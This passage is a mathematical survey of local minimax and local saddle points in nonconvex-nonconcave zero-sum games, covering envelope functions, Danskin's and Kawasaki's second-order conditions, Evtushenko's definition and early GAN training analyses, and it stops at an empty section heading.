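# Local minimax and local robust points in nonconvex-nonconcave games: definitions and second-order conditions

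## Two-player zero-sum games and their global solutions

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's loss is the other's gain. The min-player picks a point x from a set X, and the max-player picks a point y from a set Y. The min-player then pays the max-player f(x,y), so the min-player wants the payoff function f to be small and the max-player wants it to be large. In the games below, x and y are vectors of real numbers, and f is differentiable as many times as needed. The theory goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1920s, and for decades it dealt mostly with payoffs whose shape guarantees a solution. Machine learning introduced payoffs without that shape, which led to disagreement over what should count as a solution. Local saddle points and local minimax points are two of the proposed solution concepts, both adapted from older, global ones.

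### Order of play

Suppose first that the players move at once, neither seeing the other's choice. A sensible resting place is then a pair (x*,y*) that neither player would leave alone. Game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium, and in a zero-sum game it is also a global saddle point:

f(x*,y) ≤ f(x*,y*) ≤ f(x,y*) for every x in X and y in Y.

Now let the min-player move first and the max-player see x before answering. This is a Stackelberg game, with a leader and a follower. The leader has to judge each x by the worst reply to it, which the global envelope function records:

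φ(x) = the supremum of f(x,y) over all y in Y.

A global minimax point is a pair (x*,y*) in which x* minimises φ and y* maximises f(x*,·). Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, call y* a "certificate" because it serves only to show the worst case at x*. If the max-player moves first instead, the relevant envelope is ψ(y), the infimum of f(x,y) over x in X. A global maximin point is a pair in which y* maximises ψ and x* minimises f(·,y*).

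Moving second never hurts. For any x and y, ψ(y) ≤ f(x,y) ≤ φ(x), so the largest value of ψ cannot exceed the smallest value of φ:

max ψ(y) ≤ min φ(x).

This inequality is weak duality, and it holds for every f. Strong duality is the case of equality, and it is much rarer.

A pair is a global saddle point exactly when it is both global minimax and global maximin. By definition, a minimax point satisfies the left half of the saddle inequality and a maximin point satisfies the right half, so a pair that is both is a saddle point. Conversely, at a saddle point φ(x*) = f(x*,y*) = ψ(y*), so by weak duality x* minimises φ and y* maximises ψ. It also follows that under strong duality any minimiser of φ forms a saddle point with any maximiser of ψ.

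The payoff f = xy on the whole plane shows why both conditions matter. Its envelope φ is 0 at x = 0 and infinite everywhere else, so every pair (0,y) is global minimax. By the same reasoning, every pair (x,0) is global maximin. The only pair in both sets is (0,0), which is the unique saddle point.

### Games without a saddle point

Both kinds of solution can exist and still never coincide. Zhang and colleagues give the example

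f(x,y) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy, with x and y any real numbers.

When the min-player moves first and chooses a nonzero x, the max-player can make xy, and therefore f, arbitrarily large, so φ(x) is infinite. If x = 0, the payoff is 0 for every y. The minimax value is therefore 0, and the global minimax points are all the pairs (0,y).

If the max-player moves first instead and chooses y = 0, the min-player faces x⁴/4 − x²/2, whose minimum is −1/4, at x = ±1. Any other y is worse for the max-player, because the min-player can choose whichever of ±1 has the opposite sign to y and reduce the payoff to −1/4 − |y|. The maximin value is therefore −1/4, attained at (1,0) and (−1,0). It differs from the minimax value by 1/4, so strong duality fails and no saddle point exists.

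The order of play can matter even on a bounded domain. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give the example (x − y)² with x and y both between 0 and 1. If the max-player moves first, the min-player copies y and the value is 0. If the min-player moves first, the best choice is x = 1/2, and the max-player then chooses y = 0 or y = 1, which gives 1/4. The envelope here is the larger of x² and (1 − x)². It has a kink at its lowest point, which suggests that minimising an envelope calls for derivatives of a maximum.

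The last game has minimax points at (1/2,0) and (1/2,1). Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020) note in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* that a continuous f on closed and bounded sets always has a global minimax point, though it may not have a saddle point. A saddle point does exist if the players can choose probability distributions over their choices, but a training run normally produces one set of weights rather than a distribution over many.

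### What convexity guarantees, and why neural networks lose it

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph, and concave if the line never passes above it. The classical theorems assume that the payoff f(x,y) is convex in x and concave in y. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that strong duality holds when f is linear in each argument and both players choose from simplexes, that is, sets of probability vectors. *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) weakened these requirements. It assumes that X and Y are convex and compact, and that, with the other variable fixed, the points x where f(x,y) is below any given level form a convex set, as do the points y where it is above any given level. It also assumes a mild form of continuity, which every continuous f satisfies. Under these conditions, the value of the game is the same whichever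 player moves first. If f is continuous, the envelopes also attain their best values, so a saddle point exists.

Even a very small neural network violates the assumption. A network with one hidden unit and no nonlinearity maps an input z to w₂w₁z. If it is trained to return z, its squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)², up to a constant factor. This error is 0 at the weights (1,1) and (−1,−1) but 1 at their midpoint (0,0), so it is not convex. Larger networks have many more symmetries like this sign flip, and when the max-player's choice also passes through a network, concavity in y fails for similar reasons. A game is nonconvex-nonconcave when f is neither convex in x nor concave in y, and the classical theorems do not apply to such games.

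### Two games from machine learning

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random noise z into artificial samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real. Let x be the generator's weights and y the discriminator's. The payoff that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced is

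f(x,y) = E[log D_y(s)] + E[log(1 − D_y(G_x(z)))],

where s is a real sample, G_x(z) is an artificial one and E denotes an average. The max-player wants D_y close to 1 on real data and close to 0 on artificial data. The min-player wants to spoil the second part.

If the discriminator may be any function, the envelope has a closed form. The best reply to a generator with density p_g is D = p_data/(p_data + p_g). Substituting this D into the payoff gives φ = −log 4 + 2·JSD(p_data, p_g), where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The envelope is lowest, at −log 4, when the artificial samples have exactly the distribution of the real ones. The payoff is also convex in p_g. But training adjusts the generator's weights rather than p_g, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that the network introduces multiple critical points.

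GAN games can also lack saddle points. When the generator can reproduce the data distribution, a saddle point exists and pairs that generator with a constant discriminator. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, proved that a saddle point may not exist when the generator cannot reproduce the distribution. In their example, the data are Gaussian with standard deviation σ above 1, and the generator is linear, Wz + u, with W constrained to keep the standard deviation of its samples at 1 or below. The original GAN game then has no Nash equilibrium. For instance, at W = I and u = 0, the best discriminator rates samples as more likely to be real the further they lie from the centre, because the real data spread wider. The generator can then improve its payoff against that fixed discriminator by shifting all its samples outwards.

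Adversarial training is the second game. Its aim is a classifier that small, deliberate changes to the input cannot fool. Let x be the classifier's weights, and let y collect one perturbation δᵢ for each training image zᵢ with label cᵢ. The payoff is the average loss

f(x,y) = (1/N) Σ L(x, zᵢ + δᵢ, cᵢ),

with every δᵢ confined to a set of allowed changes, for instance a small maximum change per pixel. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the problem in this form, as the minimisation over weights of an expected worst-case loss. Jin and colleagues stress that both games are sequential in their standard formulation: somebody picks a generator or a classifier, and the opponent replies to it.

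Neither game is quite zero-sum in practice. Early in GAN training the discriminator rejects artificial samples so confidently that the generator's gradient nearly vanishes, so Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the generator maximise log D_y(G_x(z)) instead. Adversarial training has a deeper problem. The defender cares about classification error, but gradient methods cannot use it because it jumps between 0 and 1, so engineers substitute a smooth loss such as cross-entropy. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows that this substitution voids the guarantees on robustness. Suppose there are three classes. An attack that leaves the true class at probability 0.40 and the others at 0.30 each has a cross-entropy of 0.92, and the classifier is still right. An attack that leaves the true class at 0.45 and a rival at 0.55 has a cross-entropy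 of 0.80, and the classifier is wrong. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first attack, although only the second causes an error. Robey and colleagues therefore give the two players different objectives, as does *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). The zero-sum form remains standard in the theory, but solving it guarantees less about robustness than one might hope.

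### Why the global problem is out of reach

A global minimax point may exist but be impossible to find in reasonable time. If f does not depend on y, the game reduces to minimising a nonconvex function, which is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works on every instance, and few expect one. The max-player's problem can also be NP-hard, even with x fixed. Finding the worst perturbation in adversarial training is an example, as *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out. Saddle points are hard to find too, since Daskalakis and colleagues proved that even deciding whether an approximate one exists is NP-hard.

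Combining the minimization over x with the maximization over y probably makes the problem harder. The question "is there an x such that f(x,y) stays below t for every y?" has a "there is" followed by a "for every", and questions of this form belong naturally to a class called Σ₂ᵖ. According to *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023), most researchers believe that this class is larger than NP.

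These are worst-case results, and the problem can be easier in practice. Mądry and colleagues attacked individual images from 100,000 random starting points each and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Because they could not rule out an isolated, much worse perturbation that gradient methods miss, the evidence supports treating the inner problem as manageable for gradient-based attackers, but not as solved.

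In ordinary minimisation, one usually settles for a local minimum when a global one is out of reach. Settling for local solutions is more problematic in a game, because once y* is only a local maximiser, φ no longer describes what the min-player faces, and whether x* is optimal depends on how far the max-player may move in reply. *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (November 2026) still described the interaction of the two players as complicating both the definition of local optimality and the design of algorithms.

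### Gradients, Hessian blocks and the Schur complement

Local notions use derivatives at a candidate point (x*,y*). The gradients of f in x and in y collect its first derivatives with respect to the coordinates of each variable. A point is stationary if both gradients are zero there. With constraints, stationarity requires only that neither player can improve their payoff to first order by a permitted move.

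Even this modest goal can be hard to achieve. In minimisation, gradient descent reaches an approximate local minimum in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error. For games, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that finding an approximate stationary point is PPAD-hard when every coordinate ranges between 0 and 1. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The best-known of these is computing Nash equilibria in general games. Later that year, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) extended the result to quadratic payoffs in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*. In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) proved a related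 hardness result for high-precision answers when each player controls a single number. So although a local theory makes solutions easier to recognise, it doesn't guarantee that they can be found efficiently.

Stationarity alone cannot tell a minimum from a maximum, and for that one needs second derivatives. They form a matrix, the Hessian, which splits into blocks:

- A holds the second derivatives in x alone,
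- B holds those in y alone,
- C holds the mixed ones, with a row for each coordinate of x and a column for each coordinate of y.

A symmetric matrix M is positive definite if vᵀMv > 0 for every nonzero vector v, and negative definite if vᵀMv < 0 for every such v. It is positive semidefinite if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every v, and negative semidefinite if vᵀMv ≤ 0. A payoff convex in x has a positive semidefinite A at every point, and one concave in y has a negative semidefinite B.

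The two players' curvatures combine in the Schur complement,

A − C B⁻¹ Cᵀ,

which requires B to be invertible. It comes straight out of the envelope of a quadratic game. Take f = ½xᵀAx + xᵀCy + ½yᵀBy with B negative definite. The max-player's best reply to x is y = −B⁻¹Cᵀx, and putting it back into f gives φ(x) = ½xᵀ(A − C B⁻¹ Cᵀ)x. The Schur complement is thus the curvature the min-player meets once the max-player has responded.

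Jin and colleagues plot the function f = −x² + 5xy − y². Its Hessian has rows (−2, 5) and (5, −2), so A = −2, B = −2 and C = 5, and the Schur complement is −2 − 5·(−1/2)·5 = 10.5. Direct calculation gives the same value, since the best reply is y = 5x/2 and the envelope φ(x) = 21x²/4 has second derivative 10.5. If y stays at 0, the payoff is −x² and the min-player gains by moving away from x = 0, so (0,0) is not a saddle point. When the max-player can reply, x = 0 is the min-player's best choice, so (0,0) is a global minimax point. The game has no maximin point, because for any fixed y the min-player can drive the payoff to minus infinity.

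## Minimising a maximum: derivatives and the first local definition, 1966 to 1992

A min-player who moves first has to minimise an envelope, and envelopes often have kinks at their lowest points. The usual method of finding a point with zero gradient and then checking the second derivatives fails at a kink. Between 1966 and 1992, several mathematicians worked out what to check instead. They were writing about optimisation in general, but the later theory of local solutions in games is based on their results.

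### The local envelope function

Take a candidate point (x*,y*) and a radius ε above zero. The local envelope function gives the worst case for the min-player when the max-player has to stay within ε of y*:

φ_ε(x) = the maximum of f(x,y) over all y in Y with ‖y − y*‖ ≤ ε.

A larger ε gives the max-player more replies, so the local envelope φ_ε for a larger radius lies on or above the one for a smaller radius. If y* is a local maximiser of f(x*,·), then φ_ε(x*) equals f(x*,y*) for every small ε, so the envelopes for small radii all meet at x*.

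The payoff f = xy, taken at the point (0,0), is the simplest case. The max-player answers a positive x with y = ε and a negative x with y = −ε, so

φ_ε(x) = ε|x|.

The payoff is a polynomial, but its envelope has a corner at 0, where the slope jumps from −ε to ε. Envelopes typically have a corner at their minimum. As long as a single reply is strictly the best, the min-player can usually lower the payoff against it by moving a little further, and this often remains possible until a second reply becomes just as good.

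### Danskin's theorem

A function with a corner has no gradient there, but it may still have a slope in each direction. The directional derivative of φ at x along t is

Dφ(x;t) = the limit of [φ(x + αt) − φ(x)]/α as α falls to zero through positive values.

For an envelope, this slope depends on the replies that attain the maximum at x. They form the active set Y₀(x). Suppose that f and its gradient in x are continuous and that the max-player chooses from a closed and bounded set, such as the ball in the definition of φ_ε. Then the directional derivative exists in every direction, and

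Dφ(x;t) = the maximum of ∇ₓf(x,y)ᵀt over all y in Y₀(x).

This is Danskin's theorem. Zhang and colleagues credit it to John Danskin and Vladimir Dem'yanov, who both published in 1966.

The proof bounds the envelope's rise from below and above. For the lower bound, the max-player can keep playing any active y as x moves, so the envelope rises at least as fast as f(·, y). For the upper bound, let y_α be a best reply at x + αt. At x, y_α does no better than the active replies, so the envelope rises by at most f(x + αt, y_α) − f(x, y_α). As α shrinks to zero, y_α approaches the active set, and this difference divided by α approaches the slope of f(·, y) in the direction t at an active y.

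For f = xy at x = 0, every reply gives a payoff of 0, so the active set is the whole interval from −ε to ε. The x-derivative at y is y, and the largest value of yt over this set is ε|t|. For the game (x − y)² on the unit square, the active replies at x = 1/2 are y = 0 and y = 1. The x-derivative 2(x − y) is 1 at y = 0 and −1 at y = 1, so the envelope rises with slope 1 whether the min-player moves left or right. If only one reply y is active, the envelope has an ordinary gradient, ∇ₓf(x,y).

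At a local minimum of the envelope, the slope cannot be negative in any permitted direction. If the slope is positive in every nonzero direction, x is an isolated local minimum. A smooth function cannot meet this sufficient first-order condition, because its slopes in opposite directions have opposite signs, but a function with a corner can. For f = xy, the slope ε|t| is positive for every nonzero t, so no second derivative is needed.

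### Critical directions

Second-order terms matter only in the critical directions, where the slope of the envelope is zero. For example, f = xy − x² has second derivative −2 in x at (0,0), which would rule out a minimum in ordinary calculus. But its local envelope is ε|x| − x², which is positive for 0 < |x| < ε, so x = 0 is still a local minimum of the envelope.

Zhang and colleagues show that, for a given direction t, whether t is critical does not depend on ε once ε is small enough, provided that y* is a local maximiser and x* minimises φ_ε for every small ε. The slope along t cannot be negative, and it cannot rise as ε shrinks, because the active set can only lose members. Once the slope reaches zero it therefore stays there, so it is either positive for all small ε or zero for all small ε.

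It is tempting to conclude that x* is a minimum if the envelope curves upward in every critical direction. That is wrong, and Dem'yanov (1970), in *Sufficient conditions for a local minimax*, already guarded against the mistake. His second-order condition demands a positive lower bound on the curvature in every direction whose slope lies between zero and some positive threshold, so it also covers directions that are nearly critical. Zhang and colleagues, adapting an example by Aharon Ben-Tal and Jochem Zowe, show why. The min-player controls two numbers, and the payoff is

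f = (2x₁ + x₁² + x₂²)y + x₁³.

At the origin, with y* = 0, the local envelope is ε|2x₁ + x₁² + x₂²| + x₁³. Its slope along t is 2ε|t₁|, so the critical directions are those with t₁ = 0, where the curvature is 2ε for a t of length 1. The envelope therefore has a strict local minimum at the origin along every straight line through it. But the expression between the bars vanishes on the circle of radius 1 around (−1,0), which passes through the origin. On this circle, only x₁³ remains, which is negative everywhere except at the origin. The min-player can therefore improve on the origin by moving along the circle, however short the move.

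In 1973 Dem'yanov defined second-order directional derivatives along straight lines, which miss a path of this kind. Ben-Tal and Zowe later measured curvature along parabolas x + αt + ½α²g, where the vector g bends the path. With t = (0,1) and g = (−1,0), the path is (−α²/2, α), which stays close to the circle. The envelope along it is εα⁴/4 − α⁶/8, whose curvature at the origin is 0 rather than 2ε, so the origin no longer passes a test that requires positive curvature along every parabola.

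Dem'yanov and Malozemov (1971), in *On the theory of non-linear minimax problems*, surveyed this theory, including the sufficient conditions for what they called a local minimax. They used the term for a local minimum of the maximum function, so the min-player considers only nearby points while the max-player still searches the whole of Y.

### A first local definition for both players

Evtushenko (1974), in *Some local properties of minimax problems*, restricted both players to a neighbourhood of the candidate point. Jin and colleagues restate his definition as requiring a local minimax point (x*,y*) to be a global minimax point within some neighbourhood of itself.

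His interest in such points came from constrained optimisation. Evtushenko (1975), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Technique For Nonlinear Programming*, starts from the problem of minimising F(x) subject to g(x) = 0 and h(x) ≤ 0, and turns it into a game without constraints. One player chooses x to lower

F(x) + Σ pᵢgᵢ(x) + Σ wᵢ²hᵢ(x),

and the other chooses the multipliers p and w to raise it. The multipliers put a price on breaking the constraints. Squaring each wᵢ keeps the price of an inequality from turning negative, so w itself needs no constraint. The player who sets the multipliers moves first, so the solutions are maximin points.

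The 1975 report also gives a sufficient condition for a general payoff. In the notation used here, a stationary point is an isolated local maximin point if A and CᵀA⁻¹C − B are both positive definite. Exchanging the players gives the sufficient condition for a minimax point, which is that B is negative definite and the Schur complement A − C B⁻¹ Cᵀ is positive definite. Evtushenko adds that such a point may not be a saddle point. Machine learning researchers arrived at the same test more than forty years later.

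The definition was less successful than the test. Jin and colleagues, who heard about Evtushenko's work from Oleg Burdakov, object that it is not local at all. Their example is

f(x,y) = 0.2xy − cos y, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π.

If x = 0, the payoff is −cos y, which has a maximum of 1 at y = −π and y = π. For any other x, the max-player can get 1 + 0.2π|x| by choosing y = π if x is positive and y = −π if x is negative. This is more than 1, so x = 0 is the min-player's best choice, and both (0,−π) and (0,π) are global minimax points. Since the whole rectangle is a neighbourhood of (0,−π), that point satisfies the definition.

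Now suppose that the max-player can only make small moves away from −π. The min-player can then gain by moving to the right. At x = 0.1, the best reply near −π gives about 0.937, which is below 1. In the full game, the reply near π deters the min-player because it gives about 1.063, but that reply is 2π away. If the rectangle is cut off at y = 0, the point (0,−π) no longer satisfies the definition in any neighbourhood, although f has not changed near the point.

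Danskin's theorem gives the same result in terms of slopes. In the full game, the active set at x = 0 contains −π and π, where the x-derivatives are −0.2π and 0.2π, so the envelope has a corner and rises at rate 0.2π in both directions. When y is restricted to a neighbourhood of −π, the active set contains only −π, and the local envelope has slope −0.2π at x = 0, with no corner. The gradient of f at (0,−π) is (−0.2π, 0), so the point is not even stationary.

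Second-order conditions fail too. Jin and colleagues subtract 0.03x² from the payoff, which leaves (0,−π) a global minimax point on the rectangle. At that point, A = −0.06, B = −1 and C = 0.2, so the Schur complement is −0.06 + 0.04 = −0.02, which is negative even though B is negative definite. The 1975 report lists stationarity as a necessary condition in the multiplier game, but the definition does not guarantee it for a general payoff.

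In ordinary minimisation, a point only has to be lowest in some neighbourhood, because it is then also lowest in every smaller one. In a game, a smaller neighbourhood takes options away from both players. The min-player loses alternatives to x*, which can only help x* to qualify, but the max-player loses replies that may have made the remaining alternatives worse than x*. The definition that replaced Evtushenko's in 2019 therefore requires x* to minimise φ_ε for every small ε. Every point that meets the newer definition also meets the older one, so sufficient conditions for the new notion are also sufficient for the old, but necessary conditions do not carry over.

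### Curvature from replies that almost attain the maximum

Danskin's theorem leaves out how the best reply changes as x moves, because that change affects the curvature of the envelope but not its slope. Let t be a critical direction at a stationary point (x*,y*), with y* a local maximiser. If the max-player keeps playing y*, the payoff has curvature tᵀAt along t. This is a lower bound on the curvature of the envelope, since the max-player may get a higher payoff by changing y as x moves.

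Alberto Seeger improved the bound in 1988 by moving the reply as well, to y* + αw while x moves to x* + αt. With no constraint on y near y*, the payoff along this joint path has the curvature

tᵀAt + 2tᵀCw + wᵀBw,

and the max-player chooses w to make it as large as possible. If B is negative definite, the largest value is tᵀ(A − C B⁻¹ Cᵀ)t, with the same Schur complement as in a quadratic game.

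The best reply need not move in proportion to x, however. If it moves much faster, the second derivatives of f at the point can miss the envelope's curvature altogether. Hidefumi Kawasaki found the missing term in a series of papers between 1988 and 1992. It comes from replies z near y* that almost attain the maximum at x*. Two numbers describe each of them:

- u(z) = f(x*,y*) − f(x*,z), the value the max-player loses by playing z instead of a maximiser while x stays at x*,
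- v(z) = ∇ₓf(x*,z)ᵀt, the rate at which the payoff at z grows as x moves along t.

Suppose the min-player moves to x* + αt and the max-player answers with z. Leaving aside the ordinary term ½α²tᵀAt, the payoff changes by about

−u + αv.

As a function of α this is a straight line. It starts below zero, at −u, and if v is positive it climbs, so that beyond α = u/v the reply z beats y*. No single line has any curvature, but the envelope is the maximum of all of them, and together they can trace a curve. To see which, compare the line with the parabola α²v²/(4u):

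α²v²/(4u) − (−u + αv) = (αv − 2u)²/(4u).

The right-hand side is never negative and is zero only at α = 2u/v, so the line touches the parabola at that step length and stays below it at all others. The parabola's second derivative, v²/(2u), is the curvature that the reply z can contribute.

As z approaches y*, both u(z) and v(z) go to zero, but the ratio v²/(2u) may not. If it stays away from zero along some sequence of replies, the touching points 2u/v move in towards α = 0, since 2u/v is v divided by v²/(2u). The envelope then reaches the parabola at arbitrarily small steps. Its upper curvature, meaning the largest limit of

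[φ_ε(x* + αt) − φ_ε(x*)]/(α²/2)

along any sequence of α falling to zero, is

tᵀAt + limsup v₊(z)²/(2u(z)) as z approaches y*.

Here limsup is the largest limit along any sequence of replies, v₊ is v where v is positive and 0 elsewhere, and the ratio counts as 0 where u = 0. If several maximisers share the critical slope, one computes the sum at each and takes the largest.

In the quadratic game −x² + 5xy − y² with t = 1, a reply z loses u = z² and gains at the rate v = 5z. The extra term is 25/2, and −2 + 12.5 gives 10.5, which is also the Schur complement. So far, nothing is new. But consider an example from Zhang and colleagues:

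f(x,y) = xy³ − y⁶.

At the origin every second derivative is zero, so A, B and C are all zero and Seeger's bound is 0. Kawasaki's term is nonzero, because t = 1 gives u = z⁶ and v = z³, so v²/(2u) = 1/2 for every positive z. A direct calculation gives the same value. Substituting s = y³ turns the payoff into xs − s², which is largest at s = x/2, so the envelope is x²/4 and its second derivative is 1/2.

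The best reply in this game is the cube root of x/2. If the min-player moves by 0.001, the max-player moves by about 0.079, or 79 times as far, and this ratio grows without limit as x shrinks. A reply on a straight line, y = αw, cannot match this. The envelope x²/4 is correct only when the best reply lies within the max-player's ball. For a ball of radius ε, this holds for |x| up to 2ε³, which is 0.002 when ε = 0.1. For larger |x|, the best reply available to the max-player is on the edge of the ball.

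Only positive values of v count, and ignoring this leads to mistakes. Zhang and colleagues present the origin as a local solution for the min-player when f = −x² − y⁴ + 4xy². For t = 1, u = z⁴ and v = 4z², so the extra term is 8 and the total is −2 + 8 = 6. For t = −1, however, v = −4z² is never positive, so the extra term is zero and the total is −2. The min-player can indeed gain by moving left, because if x is negative, the max-player can do no better than y = 0, which leaves −x². The origin is therefore not a solution.

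### Why a sufficient condition needs more

Kawasaki's formula gives an upper limit, so it guarantees the stated curvature only along some sequence of steps α. This is enough for a necessary condition. If x* is a local minimum of the envelope, then φ_ε(x* + αt) − φ_ε(x*) is nonnegative for every small α, so every limit of this difference divided by α²/2 is also nonnegative. A negative upper limit therefore rules out x*. A test on the lower limit would rule out more candidates, but Zhang and colleagues knew of no suitable formula for it.

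A sufficient condition has to cover every small step, and a sequence may leave gaps. Consider

f(x,y) = xy − y²/2 − x²/4,

and let the max-player choose only from 0, ±1, ±0.1, ±0.01 and so on. At the origin, A = −1/2, u = z²/2 and v = z for t = 1, so the extra term is 1 and the upper curvature is +1/2. By symmetry, t = −1 gives the same. At x = 0.1 the envelope is indeed positive, at 0.0025. At x = 0.055, however, the ideal reply of 0.055 is not available, the replies 0.01 and 0.1 are equally good, and the envelope is about −0.00026. The pattern repeats at every scale, so the envelope dips below zero arbitrarily close to the origin and x = 0 is not a local minimum. If the max-player may choose any y between −1 and 1, the gaps close, the envelope near the origin is x²/4, and x = 0 is a minimum.

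Kawasaki's sufficient condition of 1992 excludes such gaps by assuming that Y is convex and that u and v behave like powers. Along any line leading away from a relevant maximiser, at a distance δ, u must be close to a nonzero multiple of some power δᵖ and v close to a nonzero multiple of some power δ^q. In the game xy³ − y⁶, p = 6 and q = 3, so the touching point 2u/v varies like δ³ and passes through every small step length as δ shrinks. Under Kawasaki's assumption, the upper limit is an ordinary limit. Smooth payoffs satisfy the assumption whenever u and v have Taylor expansions with at least one nonzero term along each such line. The assumption fails when f(x*,·) is flat, because u is then zero throughout.

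The condition must also account for curved escape routes like the circle. For each critical direction t, it requires positive weights on some of the maximisers whose slope along t is zero, such that the weighted x-gradients sum to zero and the weighted sum of the curvatures, each including its extra term, is positive. In the circle example, the x-gradient at y is (2y, 0) and the curvature along t = (0,1) is 2y. Any weights that make the gradients sum to zero also make the curvatures sum to zero, so the origin fails the condition.

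## Local saddle points and the first analyses of GAN training, 2014 to 2020

Researchers who analysed GAN training in its early years mostly looked for local saddle points and left envelopes aside. At a local saddle point, neither network can improve on its own by a small change to its weights. This was a natural target because the original GAN game has a global saddle point whenever the generator can reproduce the data. It also matched the training method, in which each network takes gradient steps on its own objective that don't account for the other network's response.

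### Definition and tests

A pair (x*,y*) is a local saddle point, or local Nash equilibrium, if for some δ above zero

f(x*,y) ≤ f(x*,y*) ≤ f(x,y*)

whenever x is within δ of x* and y is within δ of y*. Each half of the inequality concerns one player while the other stays put, so the usual calculus of minima and maxima applies to each half separately. For games without constraints, Jin and colleagues state the resulting conditions:

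- At every local saddle point, both gradients are zero, A is positive semidefinite and B is negative semidefinite.
- Every stationary point where A is positive definite and B is negative definite is a local saddle point, and a strict one.

Neither condition involves the mixed block C. If a point meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, second derivatives cannot determine whether it is a local saddle point. For example, x⁴ − y⁴ and y⁴ − x⁴ both have A = B = 0 at the origin, but only the first has a local saddle point there.

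Adolphs, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), in *Local Saddle Point Optimization*, give an example with several stationary points:

f(x,y) = 2x² + y² + 4xy + (4/3)y³ − y⁴/4.

The x-gradient is zero when x = −y. Substituting this into the y-gradient and setting it to zero gives −y(y² − 4y + 2) = 0, so y is 0, 2 − √2 or 2 + √2. A is 4 at all three points, while B = 2 + 8y − 3y² is 2, 4√2 and −4√2, respectively. Only the last value is negative, so (−2 − √2, 2 + √2) is the only local saddle point. At the other two points, the max-player gains by moving y slightly in either direction.

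### The case for local saddle points

The definition of a local saddle point treats the players symmetrically. If they swap roles and f changes sign, the same points qualify, so the definition doesn't specify who moves first. This is the right definition when the players move simultaneously, because neither can adapt to the other's choice. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, argue that a local saddle point is the best that two non-cooperating players can hope for when f is unrestricted. If f is convex in x and concave in y, every local saddle point is also a global one.

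The test also takes little computation, because it splits into two eigenvalue problems, one per player, and doesn't require inverting B. A single negative eigenvalue of A or positive eigenvalue of B rules a point out. The strict conditions seem to miss few local saddle points. Mazumdar and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Lillian Ratliff and colleagues that local saddle points generically satisfy these conditions, meaning that almost any small change to f removes the exceptions.

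Constantinos Daskalakis and Ioannis Panageas also used local saddle points to define local optimality in their 2018 analysis of gradient methods. By then it was known that gradient descent ascent can settle at stable points that are not local saddle points, and two groups designed methods to prevent this. Adolphs and colleagues add a step along the direction in which a player's curvature has the wrong sign, so their method can settle only at local saddle points. Mazumdar and colleagues adjust the gradients to cancel the effect of C near a stationary point, so their method is attracted only to strict local saddle points.

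Mazumdar and colleagues tried their method on a GAN whose data came from eight Gaussians arranged in a circle. The GAN learned the whole distribution with their method, whereas with ordinary gradient steps from the same initial weights it soon produced only part of it. This result only mildly supports aiming for local saddle points, since the networks had just four hidden layers of 16 units each. The theory also assumes that local saddle points exist, and Mazumdar and colleagues warn that the method may diverge if there are none.

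### Games where the target is missing or degenerate

Jin and colleagues show how easily a local saddle point can fail to exist. Their payoff is

f(x,y) = sin(x + y), with x and y any real numbers.

Both first derivatives equal cos(x + y), so a point is stationary exactly when x + y = π/2 + kπ for some integer k. All the second derivatives equal −sin(x + y), so A = B = −1 when k is even and A = B = 1 when k is odd. A local saddle point needs A ≥ 0 and B ≤ 0, which is impossible here because A and B are equal and nonzero at every stationary point. The game therefore has no local or global saddle points.

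The payoff sin(x + y) depends only on the sum x + y. The max-player wants the sum to be π/2, where the payoff is 1, and the min-player wants it to be 3π/2, where the payoff is −1, so the game has no saddle point. This would still be true if the players' choices were bounded, because the sine repeats every 2π and each player could instead pick an angle on a circle, which is a closed and bounded set. The outcome depends on who moves last. A max-player who sees x can always bring the sum to π/2, so φ(x) = 1 for every x, and every point with x + y = π/2 is a global minimax point.

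Even when a GAN has a saddle point, that point may fail the strict test. Suppose the generator reproduces the data exactly and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every input. With this discriminator fixed, the payoff is −log 4 for every generator, so A is zero. The pair is a saddle point, but it passes only the semidefinite test. Mazumdar and colleagues' guarantee covers only points where A is positive definite, and Adolphs and colleagues assume that A and B are invertible at every local saddle point, so neither result applies to this equilibrium, which is the one that made saddle points attractive for GANs.

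Flat directions are common in neural networks. The two-weight error (w₁w₂ − 1)² is zero along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and its Hessian at (1,1) has eigenvalues 4 and 0. In a small GAN trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Adolphs and colleagues found that the smallest eigenvalue of the min-player's block of the Hessian settled at zero, which violates their own assumption. Ratliff and colleagues' result concerns typical payoffs, and payoffs built from neural networks are atypical because they have these flat directions.

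### Measurements on trained GANs

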